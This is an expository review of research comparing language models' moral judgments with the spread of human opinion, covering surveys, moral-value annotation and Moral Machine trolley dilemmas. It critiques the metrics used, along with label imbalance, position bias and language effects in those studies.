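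In the first case this is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, and in the second it is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. In the first case most people live among others who agree with them, while in the second the disagreement is between neighbours.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) covers only the last term, the variance of the country averages. The researchers used 19 moral issues from the World Values Survey, covering 55 countries, and eight from a 2013 Pew survey of 39 countries. For each country and issue, they compared the probabilities a model gave to statements such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and to their opposites.

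On a scale from −1 to 1, the variance between countries averaged 0.075 in the World Values Survey and 0.004 to 0.021 in the models. For the Pew questions, it averaged 0.138 in the survey and 0.006 to 0.032 in the models. Countries disagreed most about sex outside marriage and homosexuality, but in two of the models, BLOOM and Qwen, homosexuality was among the issues with the most agreement between countries.

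These variances are hard to compare because log probability differences and survey answers are in different units. The survey variances may also be slightly inaccurate, because Mohammadi and colleagues replaced "don't know" and missing answers with 0 before averaging answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Those replaced answers counted as more disapproving than "never justifiable".

The correlation between the two sets of variances doesn't depend on units, and it supports the paper's conclusion that the models' answers didn't reflect which issues divide countries. On the World Values Survey, the correlation was slightly negative for every model. On the Pew questions it reached 0.6 for two models, but that could be chance because there were only eight issues.

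These results provide little evidence about current models, because the largest model tested was GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. The study also can't show whether the models underestimated disagreement within a country, because it averaged each country's answers.

### Disagreement over what a text expresses

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, also model human disagreement, but about which moral values a text expresses. People had marked tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts for five values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A reader can see that a text appeals to loyalty without sharing the sentiment. Disagreement here is often about interpretation because, as *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* points out, moral values are often only implicit in a text and online posts give little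 context.

Skorski and Landowska assume that each text has a true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has their own rates of error. The probability that the true label of text *i* is *k* is then

Pr(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

where πₖ is how common label *k* is overall, and θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k) is the probability that annotator *j* would give the label they gave if *k* were correct. The method estimates the true labels and the error rates together, so reliable annotators count for more.

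This method treats disagreement among annotators as a sign of error. Suppose that annotators are right 80% of the time and that both labels are equally likely at the outset. If three of five annotators say a text expresses loyalty, the probability that it does is 80%. If 60 of 100 say so, the odds in favor are about a trillion to one, so a 60 to 40 split becomes near certainty. A model that always answered "loyalty" for that text would be scored as fully correct, but it would be overconfident by 40 percentage points in a test of distributional fit.

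By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They missed 19% of the moral values that the method classified as present, while the average person missed 53%. But they made more false detections, 16% compared with 10%.

Skorski and Landowska added each language model to the data as an extra annotator, so its answers helped determine the labels it was scored against. This is one reason for caution about their results. The news extracts had only about 1.3 human annotations each, so the model's answer had a lot of influence on their labels, and the models often ranked very high on these extracts.

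Results depend heavily on the standard used to judge the models. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reported nearly the opposite result, finding that language models missed 58% to 90% of the texts that expressed loyalty or sanctity. That study used older models, but it also counted a value as present if even one annotator had marked it.

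## Self-driving-car dilemmas: models against the world average

A website about self-driving-car crashes has collected far more moral choices than any record described so far. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.6 million decisions by 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories. Researchers have since put the same kind of dilemma to dozens of language models. They usually compare each model with the average of all visitors' choices, which reveals less about how much people's judgments vary than the sample size suggests.

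### The experiment

In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and someone will die either way. In one example, staying on course kills three elderly pedestrians, two men and a woman, who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the car's passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

Each session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve focus on six attributes of the characters, with two dilemmas for each: species (people or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The thirteenth is entirely random. Three more attributes vary at random: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

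There are about 26 million possible dilemmas of this kind, so each received only about 1.5 votes on average, far too few to estimate the distribution of verdicts on any one of them. But the votes do give a very precise measure of each attribute's average influence.

The visitors were also a self-selected group, mostly men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American visitors by gender, age, income and education to match a government survey, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between passengers and pedestrians. The reweighting did not account for other traits that might draw people to the site.

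### What an average effect measures

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the difference an attribute makes to a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else that varies. For age, it is

AMCE = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

Visitors spared the young in about 75% of otherwise balanced pairs and the old in about 25%. The effect of age is the difference between these shares, which was 0.49. Always sparing the young would give 1.0, ignoring age would give 0, and always sparing the old would give −1.0. Only the preferences for people over pets and for larger groups were comparably strong.

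Like a 60 to 40 vote, an effect of 0.5 can come from very different populations, such as these invented ones:

| Population | Pairs in which the young survive | People who choose the same age group twice |
|---|---|---|
| 75% always spare the young, 25% always spare the old | 75% | 100% |
| Half always spare the young, half ignore age | 75% | 75% |
| Everyone spares the young with a 75% chance | 75% | 62.5% |

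In the first population, everyone is completely decisive. A model that always spared the young would behave exactly like three quarters of these people, yet its AMCE would be twice the population's. Awad and colleagues note that visitors could follow simple rules, such as always letting the car go straight. Nobody can tell from the averages how many did. But each full session included two dilemmas about age, and the published data include anonymous user IDs, so a researcher could check how often people chose the same age group both times.

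*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, draws a common contrast between models' "almost deterministic" preferences and more graded human responses. This compares one model with millions of people combined. A fairer comparison would also test whether the model is more decisive than a single person.

### Why a good score doesn't establish distributional fit

Studies of models usually combine the nine effects into one Euclidean distance:

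D = √Σ(aₖ − hₖ)²

where aₖ is the model's AMCE for attribute k and hₖ is people's. This compares nine averages and never looks at how people or the model split on a particular dilemma.

Suppose people split 75 to 25 in favour of the young on every dilemma about age. One model always spares the young. A second spares the young in three quarters of the dilemmas and the old in the rest, and always gives the same answer to a given dilemma. The second model's AMCE is 0.5, the same as people's, while the first model's is 1.0. But the first model's total variation distance from people is 0.25 on every dilemma. The second's is 0.25 on three quarters of them and 0.75 on the rest, an average of 0.375, so it is further from people's verdicts even though its AMCE matches theirs.

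An AMCE well below 1.0 doesn't show that a model is undecided about individual dilemmas either. It may simply be giving priority to another attribute in some of them. Finding out requires repeated answers or answer probabilities for each dilemma. (A model's uncertainty is the subject of *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025), which a later section takes up.)

### Stronger preferences than people's

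In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) turned the dilemmas into text and asked four models whether "Case 1" or "Case 2" was better for autonomous driving. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model each judged 50,000 scenarios, and GPT-4 judged 10,000 because of the cost. The share of scenarios in which a model made a clear choice ranged from 80% for Llama 2 to almost 100% for PaLM 2. Takemoto left out a larger Llama 2 model because it almost never chose.

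Most of the models favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as the human participants had. The two GPT models' preferences were closest to people's overall, but GPT-4's were often much stronger. Takemoto suggests that training may reward confident predictions.

The follow-up by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, covered 52 models, including the original four. Proprietary models and open ones with more than 10 billion parameters were relatively close to people, though many put too much weight on particular principles. These are the approximate effects for the versions of GPT-4 released between March 2023 and January 2024:

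| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.6 | Over 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | Over 0.9 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 |

These six differences alone put GPT-4 at a distance of at least 0.78. A model that chose at random would have nine effects of zero and a distance of about 1.1, so GPT-4 did better than chance, but not by much. Most of its distance came from favoring the same side as people but too strongly, and it favored the opposite side only on fitness.

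Some of the exaggeration may come from the human data. Visitors saw pictures by default and could click to read a description, whereas models always read one. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among visitors who read the description. Careless clicking would also pull the human averages towards zero. If a fifth of choices were random, for example, a true effect of 0.6 would appear as 0.48. Neither explanation seems likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.1 and 0.5 for pedestrians.

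Newer versions of a model weren't reliably closer to human judgments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer than Claude 3 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further away than Claude 3 Haiku. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured law-abiding pedestrians (0.7), but later versions were close to neutral. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favouring passengers (−0.7) to favouring pedestrians just as strongly (0.7).

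### A lopsided set of options

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the program that generated Takemoto's scenarios didn't distribute the attributes evenly between the two options. In 76% of the scenarios about age, choosing "Case 1" spared the older group. A model that always answered "Case 2", whatever the scenario, would therefore have an AMCE for age of 0.51, almost exactly the human figure.

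The imbalance was similar for the other five character attributes. It was total for passengers and pedestrians, with passengers always under one label and pedestrians under the other in all 24,831 scenarios that set the two groups against each other. A model that tended to choose one label regardless of content would therefore appear to strongly favor one of the groups.

The flaw can make a model look more or less humanlike depending on the attribute, but overall it makes models look less humanlike. The published counts and the human effects above imply that a model that always chose the same label would have a distance of roughly 2, nearly twice that of random choice. With balanced options, the same model would have effects of zero and a distance of 1.1.

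It may also explain some odd results in the 2023 study, where PaLM 2 leaned towards smaller groups, people of lower status, the less fit, women, and humans over pets. A preference for "Case 2" would produce all five. When Takemoto asked why it had spared the smaller group, PaLM 2 often replied, "Because this will result in the death of fewer people," which was false. That would make sense if the label had influenced the choice and the explanation came afterwards, but Oh and Demberg didn't rerun PaLM 2, so this is only a guess. The reversal in Gemini 1.5 Flash is also suspicious, because it concerned an attribute that the original program tied completely to the labels.

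Oh and Demberg corrected the program and tested a new set of models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" in 96% and 99% of scenarios, and most of their effects were close to zero. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B had clearer preferences on several attributes, but these often differed substantially from what Takemoto had reported. The broad finding that larger models favour people over pets and more lives over fewer looks fairly reliable, but the exact distances between the models' preferences and people's do not.

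### Rewording the same dilemma

Small changes to the prompt can alter the answer even when the options are balanced. Oh and Demberg gave four open models 16 versions of each dilemma. They swapped the labels or the order of the options, replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", changed the punctuation between sections, or asked which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving.

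Llama 3.1 70B was the most stable of the four, but it gave the same answer to all 16 versions for only 12.6% of dilemmas. This test is strict because a single change among the 16 counts as a failure. When each of the other versions was compared with the original prompt, an average of 16% of the model's answers changed if the version kept the "Case" labels and 25% if it used letters. In an especially awkward format, listing "Case 2" before "Case 1" changed 37% of answers, and listing "(B)" before "(A)" changed 52%. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed without any rewording.

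The changes weren't spread evenly. Oh and Demberg took dilemmas that differed in only one character attribute and compared answers to three prompts: the original and a reworded version with each kind of label. If a model answered at random, the three answers would differ 75% of the time. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Attribute | Dilemmas on which the three answers differed |
|---|---|
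| Species | 16% |
| Number | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Age | 59% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Gender | 70% |

The model fairly consistently chose to save people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but its choices between men and women were almost random. It also lacked the clear age preference that people showed.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models aren't capable of this kind of moral reasoning. As a control, they wrote scenarios in which one option killed the characters and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with letters, so it could follow the task. A model with no strong preference between the options would also be unstable on harder dilemmas, since a small change to the prompt could change its choice. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* similarly found that verdicts on everyday dilemmas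 changed most in morally ambiguous cases. Oh and Demberg tested the rewordings only on open models, and the results may not apply to newer ones.

### What a larger model buys

The broadest replication is by Takemoto (2026), *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. It covers 75 configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, counting a model with its reasoning switched on and off as two. The distance from people fell with size according to

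D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where S is the number of parameters. Multiplying the size by ten multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10), or 0.79, so it shrinks by about 21%. A hundredfold increase shrinks it by 37%. Halving it takes a model about 1,000 times larger.

Size accounts for about half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50, with both quantities on a logarithmic scale). Enough variation remains that a small model can beat a much bigger one. The sizes of proprietary models are estimates, because their developers don't publish them. Release date explained no more of the variation once the analysis accounted for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend over time would be hard to detect.

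The percentage improvement doesn't show how good the models were. If the fit measures size in billions of parameters, as Takemoto's list of models does, its simplest version implies these typical distances:

| Parameters | Typical distance from people |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.4 |
| 10 billion | 1.1 |
| 100 billion | 0.9 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.7 |

Choosing at random gives a distance of about 1.1. By this rough calculation, the typical model with fewer than 10 billion parameters was further from people's judgments than random choice, and even the largest models were only about a third closer than random choice.

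A model can do worse than chance by having strong preferences that people don't share, or by favouring a label when the options are unbalanced. Takemoto's 2026 paper refers readers to the earlier studies for details of the scenarios and doesn't mention the imbalance. If it was still present, part of the improvement with size could come from larger models relying less on the labels and more on the story. Larger models would then be better at reading the question, but not necessarily closer to people's priorities. Rerunning the 75 configurations with balanced options would show how much of the trend remains.

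### Why reasoning helps here

Models that reason before answering were closer to people in the 2026 study, and the benefit was largest for small models. With size again measured in billions of parameters, the fitted coefficients imply that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% at one billion, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion. The benefit disappears at around 500 billion.

This seems to conflict with Ni and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were usually worse at predicting how human labellers would divide on contested items, but the two studies used different tasks. Ni and colleagues asked models what share of people would choose each label, and scored the prediction for each item. Takemoto asked for the model's own choice and scored only averages over thousands of dilemmas.

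Reasoning could easily help a model match people's average preferences but make it worse at predicting how they split on each dilemma. A crash scenario lists up to ten characters, who dies in each case and who is breaking the law. Working through it step by step may stop a small model from losing track of the details or choosing the same label by default, which would bring its averages closer to people's. But it could also lead the model to settle firmly on one answer to each dilemma, which would make its predictions of a split worse. The AMCE distance wouldn't necessarily detect this. Researchers could test for both effects by asking the same models for repeated choices and for predicted shares on the same dilemmas, with enough human votes on each.

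### Objections to the original experiment

All of these studies treat the visitors' choices as the target. But Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the experiment made people look more willing to discriminate than they are, because visitors who thought a car should ignore gender had no way to say so.

Researchers asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should treat different groups, one attribute at a time. Some had to choose a group to save, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% took it. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

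Average effects depend heavily on the setting. The first of those figures, saving women 87.7% of the time, corresponds to an effect of about 0.75, compared with roughly 0.1 in the Moral Machine. One likely reason is that Bigman and Gray's participants could only consider gender, while the website's visitors could also consider who was breaking the law or whether the car had to swerve. The two studies' populations differed too.

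Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equality because only the first two options mentioned killing. The third, treating lives equally, could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues reported that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. But it remained high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). On lawfulness, a slight majority (53.1%) now preferred to save the law-abiding.

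The reply also pointed out that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices. If 80% of visitors had done so, the effect of age would have been at most 0.20, even if everyone else had always spared the young, but it was 0.49. So either the visitors differed greatly from Bigman and Gray's participants, or many people who favour equality as a policy still save the child when they have to choose.

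Awad and colleagues also let visitors open a page after their session with a slider for each attribute, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for people over pets, more lives, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. The most common position for gender, fitness and social status was the midpoint, although the same visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. This is good evidence that the age preference didn't come entirely from the forced choice. It is weaker evidence than a fresh survey would give, because each slider started at an estimate based on the person's earlier answers, which may have influenced where they left it.

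Whether the visitors' choices are a good target depends on the purpose of the comparison. They are a reasonable target for a model that has to predict what people do when they must pick a group, but a poor guide to the rules people want a car to follow, at least for gender and status. A model that gave no weight to those attributes would score worse on the AMCE distance, even though most of Bigman and Gray's participants took the same position.

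When six models in *Act or Escalate* (2026) could pass a Moral Machine dilemma to a human instead of deciding it, they did so 68% to 100% of the time. The firm preferences models showed in the other studies may therefore come partly from being told to pick a case. But handing a decision to a human doesn't show that the models favor treating both groups equally, as Bigman and Gray's participants did.

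## Self-driving-car dilemmas across languages and countries

Most studies use the world average as a target, but visitors from different countries chose differently. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries, each with at least 100 visitors, and sorted them into three clusters with similar preferences. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, China and many Muslim-majority countries, and the Southern cluster includes much of Latin America. The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of high status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets than the other two clusters.

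The differences between countries are mostly of degree. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) uses country scores from the experiment's website, which rescales each effect so that the weakest of 117 countries gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. For sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0. Japanese visitors still favoured larger groups on average, but less than visitors from any other country did. In all 117 countries, visitors on average also favoured the young and people of high status.

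The figures for small countries are imprecise. If 100 visitors each answer two dilemmas about age, the margin of error on the effect of age is about ±0.12, compared with a worldwide effect of 0.49.

### One set of dilemmas in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put the same kind of dilemma to 19 models in 107 languages. They wrote 460 short scenarios in English, most of which involve a choice between two groups that differ in one attribute (species, number, age, gender, fitness or status), and used Google Translate for the other languages. Their dataset, MultiTP, includes each scenario with its options in both orders, for a total of 460 × 107 × 2 = 98,440 prompts.

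Models often refuse such questions, so each prompt ends with the start of an answer ("it should save...") for the model to complete. The model names a group instead of choosing a label such as "Case 1", which avoids the label preferences that Oh and Demberg found in earlier work. Even so, GPT-3 refused 12% of the time and newer models refused more often, particularly when the groups differed in gender, so the gender results may come from an unrepresentative subset of scenarios.

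The models ran at temperature 0 and gave one answer per prompt. For each attribute, a model's preference is the share of scenarios in which it spares a given group, such as the young. The distance between a model's preferences and people's is Euclidean, as in the English-language studies, but it compares six shares instead of nine effects. It ranges from 0 to about 2.45. A model's overall score is its average distance across all the languages, weighted by number of speakers.

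### Barely as good as a coin toss

Jin and colleagues conclude that few models match people well. Adding simple baselines makes the results look worse. The worldwide effects imply that people spare humans over pets about 80% of the time, larger groups 80%, the young 75%, people of high status 65%, the fit 60% and women 55%. A model that tossed a coin would have shares of 50% throughout, so its distance would be

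√(0.30² + 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.53

None of the 19 models did better than that. Here are eight of them, followed by estimates for the coin toss and for a model that always takes the more popular side:

| Source of the answers | Distance from people | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 94.1% |
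| GPT-3 | 0.64 | 87.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.17 | 99.2% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 1.20 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.45 | 99.5% |
| Coin toss (estimate) | 0.53 | 50% |
| Always the more popular side (estimate) | 0.79 | 100% |

The models closest to people tended to change their answers most when the options swapped places. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between consistency and distance from people is about 0.7. The score therefore partly rewards indecision, whatever its cause.

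Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o Mini's poor score mainly to a lack of variety in its answers. For instance, it always spared people over pets. But a model that always took the more popular side would score only about 0.79, so GPT-4o Mini must also have taken the less popular side on several attributes, unless the human figures behind the scores differ a lot from the worldwide averages.

Averaging over languages can also make a model seem closer to people than it is within each language. Llama 3.1 70B's average shares are close to people's on everything except gender (it spared women 85% of the time), and their distance from the worldwide human shares is only about 0.32. Its distance within a language is larger, averaging 0.55, but errors in opposite directions cancel out when the languages are combined.

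### Why rarer languages didn't score worse

The paper reports that fit varies between languages but is no worse in languages with fewer speakers. Llama 3.1 70B's distance was 0.38 in Chinese and 0.68 in Spanish, which are widely spoken, and 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.59 in Catalan, which have fewer speakers. Its distance averaged 0.54 over the five most spoken languages and 0.53 over six smaller ones that the paper lists. Across the 19 models, the correlation between distance and number of speakers ranged from −0.07 to 0.09.

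This is weak evidence that models work equally well in every language. A model that can't understand a language and answers at random will score about 0.53, which matches the best model's average, so failing to understand hardly worsens a model's score. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to how much text in a language a model has learned from. Dutch, for example, has far fewer speakers than Bengali but probably more text online.

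One result does look like a failure to understand. Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four groups by Llama 3.1 70B's preferences. In three groups, the model always spared people over pets. The fourth has 24 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Hmong and Georgian. The published overall share is 87%, which implies that the model spared people only about 43% of the time in those 24 languages, if every language counts equally. It seems more likely that the model misread many of the sentences than that it had learned a local preference for pets, although the group also includes Dutch, which counts against this explanation.

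The groups don't follow cultural lines. English is grouped with Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Serbian is in a different group from Croatian and Bosnian, and Zulu is in a different group from Xhosa, a closely related language spoken in the same country.

The dataset also contains an accidental test of how stable such groups are. Its list of 107 languages includes Hebrew twice, because the translation software has two codes for it. Based on GPT-3's answers, one copy falls in a group with French and Arabic and the other in a group with German and Japanese, a split that differences between populations can't explain.

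### Other reasons for a difference between languages

Translation may have changed some of the dilemmas. "Large man", for example, could become "tall man" or "great man". Jin and colleagues paid crowd workers to rate the translations from 1 to 5, and collected 169 responses covering 44 languages. Most of these languages averaged at least 3, but many had only one rater. Southern Sotho's 5 and Polish's 2.3 each came from one person. The Polish score is surprising, since machines usually translate Polish well. Another 63 languages had no raters, so the check provides little evidence about translation quality across the whole dataset.

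Even small changes of wording can change a model's answers. GPT-4 wrote five versions of the opening sentence, and Llama 3 8B and 70B answered the scenarios with each version in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed in 76% of scenarios, compared with 37.5% for random answers. Between any two versions, about one answer in five changed. So some of the variation between languages would probably also appear between two wordings in the same language.

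A share of 50% is especially hard to interpret. In a group of 17 languages that includes Hungarian, Kazakh and Thai, Llama 3.1 70B spared the fitter group about half the time. It may have ignored fitness, or it may have always chosen the group listed first, which gives exactly 50% when every scenario appears in both orders. Its overall consistency of 95% doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the fitness scenarios in those languages make up only about 2% of all prompts. All of them could depend on the order without bringing the overall figure below 95%.

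A 50% share, like a low AMCE, doesn't show that the model is undecided about any one dilemma. MultiTP can't test whether the model is undecided with single answers at temperature 0.

Languages and countries also don't match one to one. Jin and colleagues suggest scoring a country by averaging the model's answers in its main languages, weighted by number of native speakers. Eighteen countries, including Spain and Argentina, count as purely Spanish-speaking, so the model's answers are identical for all of them and any difference in their scores comes from the human answers. India counts as Hindi and English only, while Malayalam, which tens of millions of Indians speak, counts only towards Oman. Latin and Esperanto aren't assigned to any country. The main text describes this mapping as part of the method, but according to an appendix the main analysis doesn't use it, so it's unclear whose choices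 the model is compared with in each language.

When a model reasons before answering, both the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning can affect its verdict. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave nine such models everyday dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them which of the two languages to reason in. Changing the language of the dilemma shifted the rate of blame by 3.5 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the reasoning shifted it by 7.2. A model that always reasons in English may therefore show smaller differences between users' languages. MultiTP can't be used to measure this effect because the models it tested complete a sentence without reasoning first.

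### Opposite results for the same model

*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) covered only ten languages but used the Moral Machine website's own translations. Five of the 12 models tested gave too few valid answers, and three chose more or less at random. Invalid answers were much more common in some languages than in others, spoiling 38% of sessions in Arabic and 1% in English.

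Each language was assigned to the human cluster that contains most of the countries where it is official, which left Spanish as the only Southern language. No model's preferences grouped the languages the way the human clusters do, which agrees with the groups in MultiTP.

Llama 3 70B was the second closest model to people in MultiTP but the furthest from them in this study, where it preferred to spare pets, smaller groups, people of low status and passengers, all the reverse of what people preferred. Its root-mean-square error was 0.67, about twice the roughly 0.32 of the models that chose at random. Exactly reversing people's preferences would also produce about twice the error of random choice.

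A likely explanation is that the model misread the task. The prompt asked it to choose between two outcomes, each describing who would die, and picking the group to save instead would produce this pattern. An error in the analysis is less likely, because Gemini 1.0 Pro favoured people over pets in the same study.

Other studies of Llama models with 70 billion parameters also suggest that the format matters:

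| Study | How the model answers | Larger or smaller group? |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Completes a sentence by naming a group | Larger, 80% to 83% of the time |
| bin Ahmad and Takemoto | "Case 1" or "Case 2", in English | Larger |
| Vida and colleagues | "1" or "2" | Smaller |
| Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* | "A" or "B" | Larger group 59 points less often than people |

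The versions of Llama differ, so the format may not explain everything. But until a model gives the same answer in several formats, differences between its answers in different languages are hard to attribute to culture.

### Telling the model which country to represent

If language is a poor proxy for country, researchers can name the country instead. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of three models, told to respond as people of various Western or Eastern nationalities, with those of visitors from the same part of the world. On the nine-attribute distance, where random choice scores about 1.1, GPT-4o was 0.84 from Western visitors when answering as a Westerner and 0.72 from Eastern visitors when answering as an Easterner. Without a persona, it was 0.85 from the world average.

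The improvement for the Eastern persona is hard to interpret because the human comparison group changed along with the prompt. GPT-4o might have been just as close to Eastern visitors without the persona. Comparing the answers under each persona with both groups of visitors would show whether the persona had moved GPT-4o towards the right group.

Other personas changed the models' answers too much. GPT-4o's answers as a conservative and as a progressive were 0.48 apart, although conservative and progressive visitors barely differed. Llama 2 mostly stopped answering, with valid answers falling from 93% without a persona to 22% as a Westerner and 33% as an Easterner.

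Dao-Sy and colleagues used MultiTP scenarios for 20 countries, each in the country's own language, and added a paragraph about the country's values based on the World Values Survey. This reduced the average distance for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, only from 0.454 to 0.452. A method that combines the model's answers as four personas from the country with its earlier answers for that country reduced the distance to 0.346.

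They then tested whether such gains were specific to each country, using two other models, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. Replacing each country's profile with that of a random other country raised the average distance from 0.356 to 0.357 for the 7B model and from 0.395 to 0.412 for the 14B model. The correct profile worked better in only 11 or 12 of the 20 countries.

A second check shuffled only the human data across countries, so the model's answers for Japan might be compared with Mexican visitors' choices. If the model's answers reflected national differences, the correct pairing should have had a smaller distance than most of the 1,000 shuffled ones. It didn't, with or without the method, and it usually did slightly worse.

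Most of the gain probably came from making the models less decisive. For four of the seven models in the main experiment, simply dividing the gap between the two options' scores by eight brought the answers closer to people than the full method did. That adjustment contains no information about any country. (It was chosen with the human data in view, so it shows what the measure rewards and isn't a fair competitor.)

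Ng and Kasneci tested directly whether models' preferences rank countries in the same order as people's preferences do. They changed the question from whom a car should spare to whom a robot should help first, and asked four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. Each model answered every prompt 100 times. The models largely failed to reproduce the human ranking, partly because they often chose the larger group almost every time, whatever the country. However, the human scores come from dilemmas about fatal crashes, and people's preferences about whom a robot should help first might rank the four countries differently.

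Survey studies have found a similar pattern. Mohammadi and colleagues found that models understate differences between countries, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) concluded that DeepSeek R1 captures something like an average view across countries. In Ng and Kasneci's experiment, prompts with contrasting examples from different cultures improved results most consistently, while instructions to reason sometimes made the ordering worse. Models may therefore be able to use information about how countries differ when a prompt includes it, even if naming the country isn't enough to bring it out.

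## Telling overconfidence from false division

A large distance between a model's judgments and people's can have several causes. The model may give one verdict on a case that divides people, or divided verdicts on a case on which they agree. It may also be choosing whichever option comes first, or reading the story differently than people do. Distinguishing these causes requires a few checks beyond measuring the distance.

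### Find where the error lies

The easiest check uses the data already collected. For each case, it subtracts the human consensus from the share of the model's responses that give its most common verdict, then averages the differences within bands of consensus. Positive differences on contested cases suggest overconfidence, and negative differences on clear cases suggest false division.

The subtraction should come before the averaging. Suppose ten cases each have a consensus of 97%, and a model gives the popular verdict every time on eight of them and never on the other two. Over the ten cases, 80% of its answers match the popular verdict. That looks like false division, but the model answered every case consistently and got two of them wrong.

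Errors on clear cases are often of this kind, judging by *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), by Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues. They wrote 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice and could take either of two actions, such as an empathetic one and a detached one. Ten people chose the better action in each scenario. Twenty-five models each replied 20 times in their own words, and another model recorded which action each reply recommended.

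When people were evenly divided, a model's replies still agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. With only ten votes per scenario, some of those scenarios probably weren't evenly divided in the wider population. But if every population split was equally likely before the vote, the 20 replies of a model that perfectly matched the population would agree only about 64% of the time. When at least eight of the ten people agreed, even some of the most advanced models usually recommended the opposite action in 15% to 20% of scenarios. Chance explains little of this, because after an 8 to 2 vote there is only about a 3% probability that most of the population is on the other side.

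The models answered divisive scenarios so consistently that most of their mistakes on clear ones were probably firm answers too. However, the study tested advice rather than judgments of wrongdoing, and the models were prompted to commit to one action.

### Swap the order and reword the question

Take the version of the brother's story in which paying would mean falling behind on the rent, and 97% of people call the refusal acceptable. A researcher asks a model for its verdict 40 times and gets these invented results:

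| Options, in the order shown | "Acceptable" | "Unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, unacceptable | 20 | 0 |
| Unacceptable, acceptable | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The model always chose the first option, which shows a position bias and no moral division. Its total differs from people's by 47 percentage points, which on its own would look like severe false division.

Entropy separates the two explanations:

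entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within each order + inconsistency between orders

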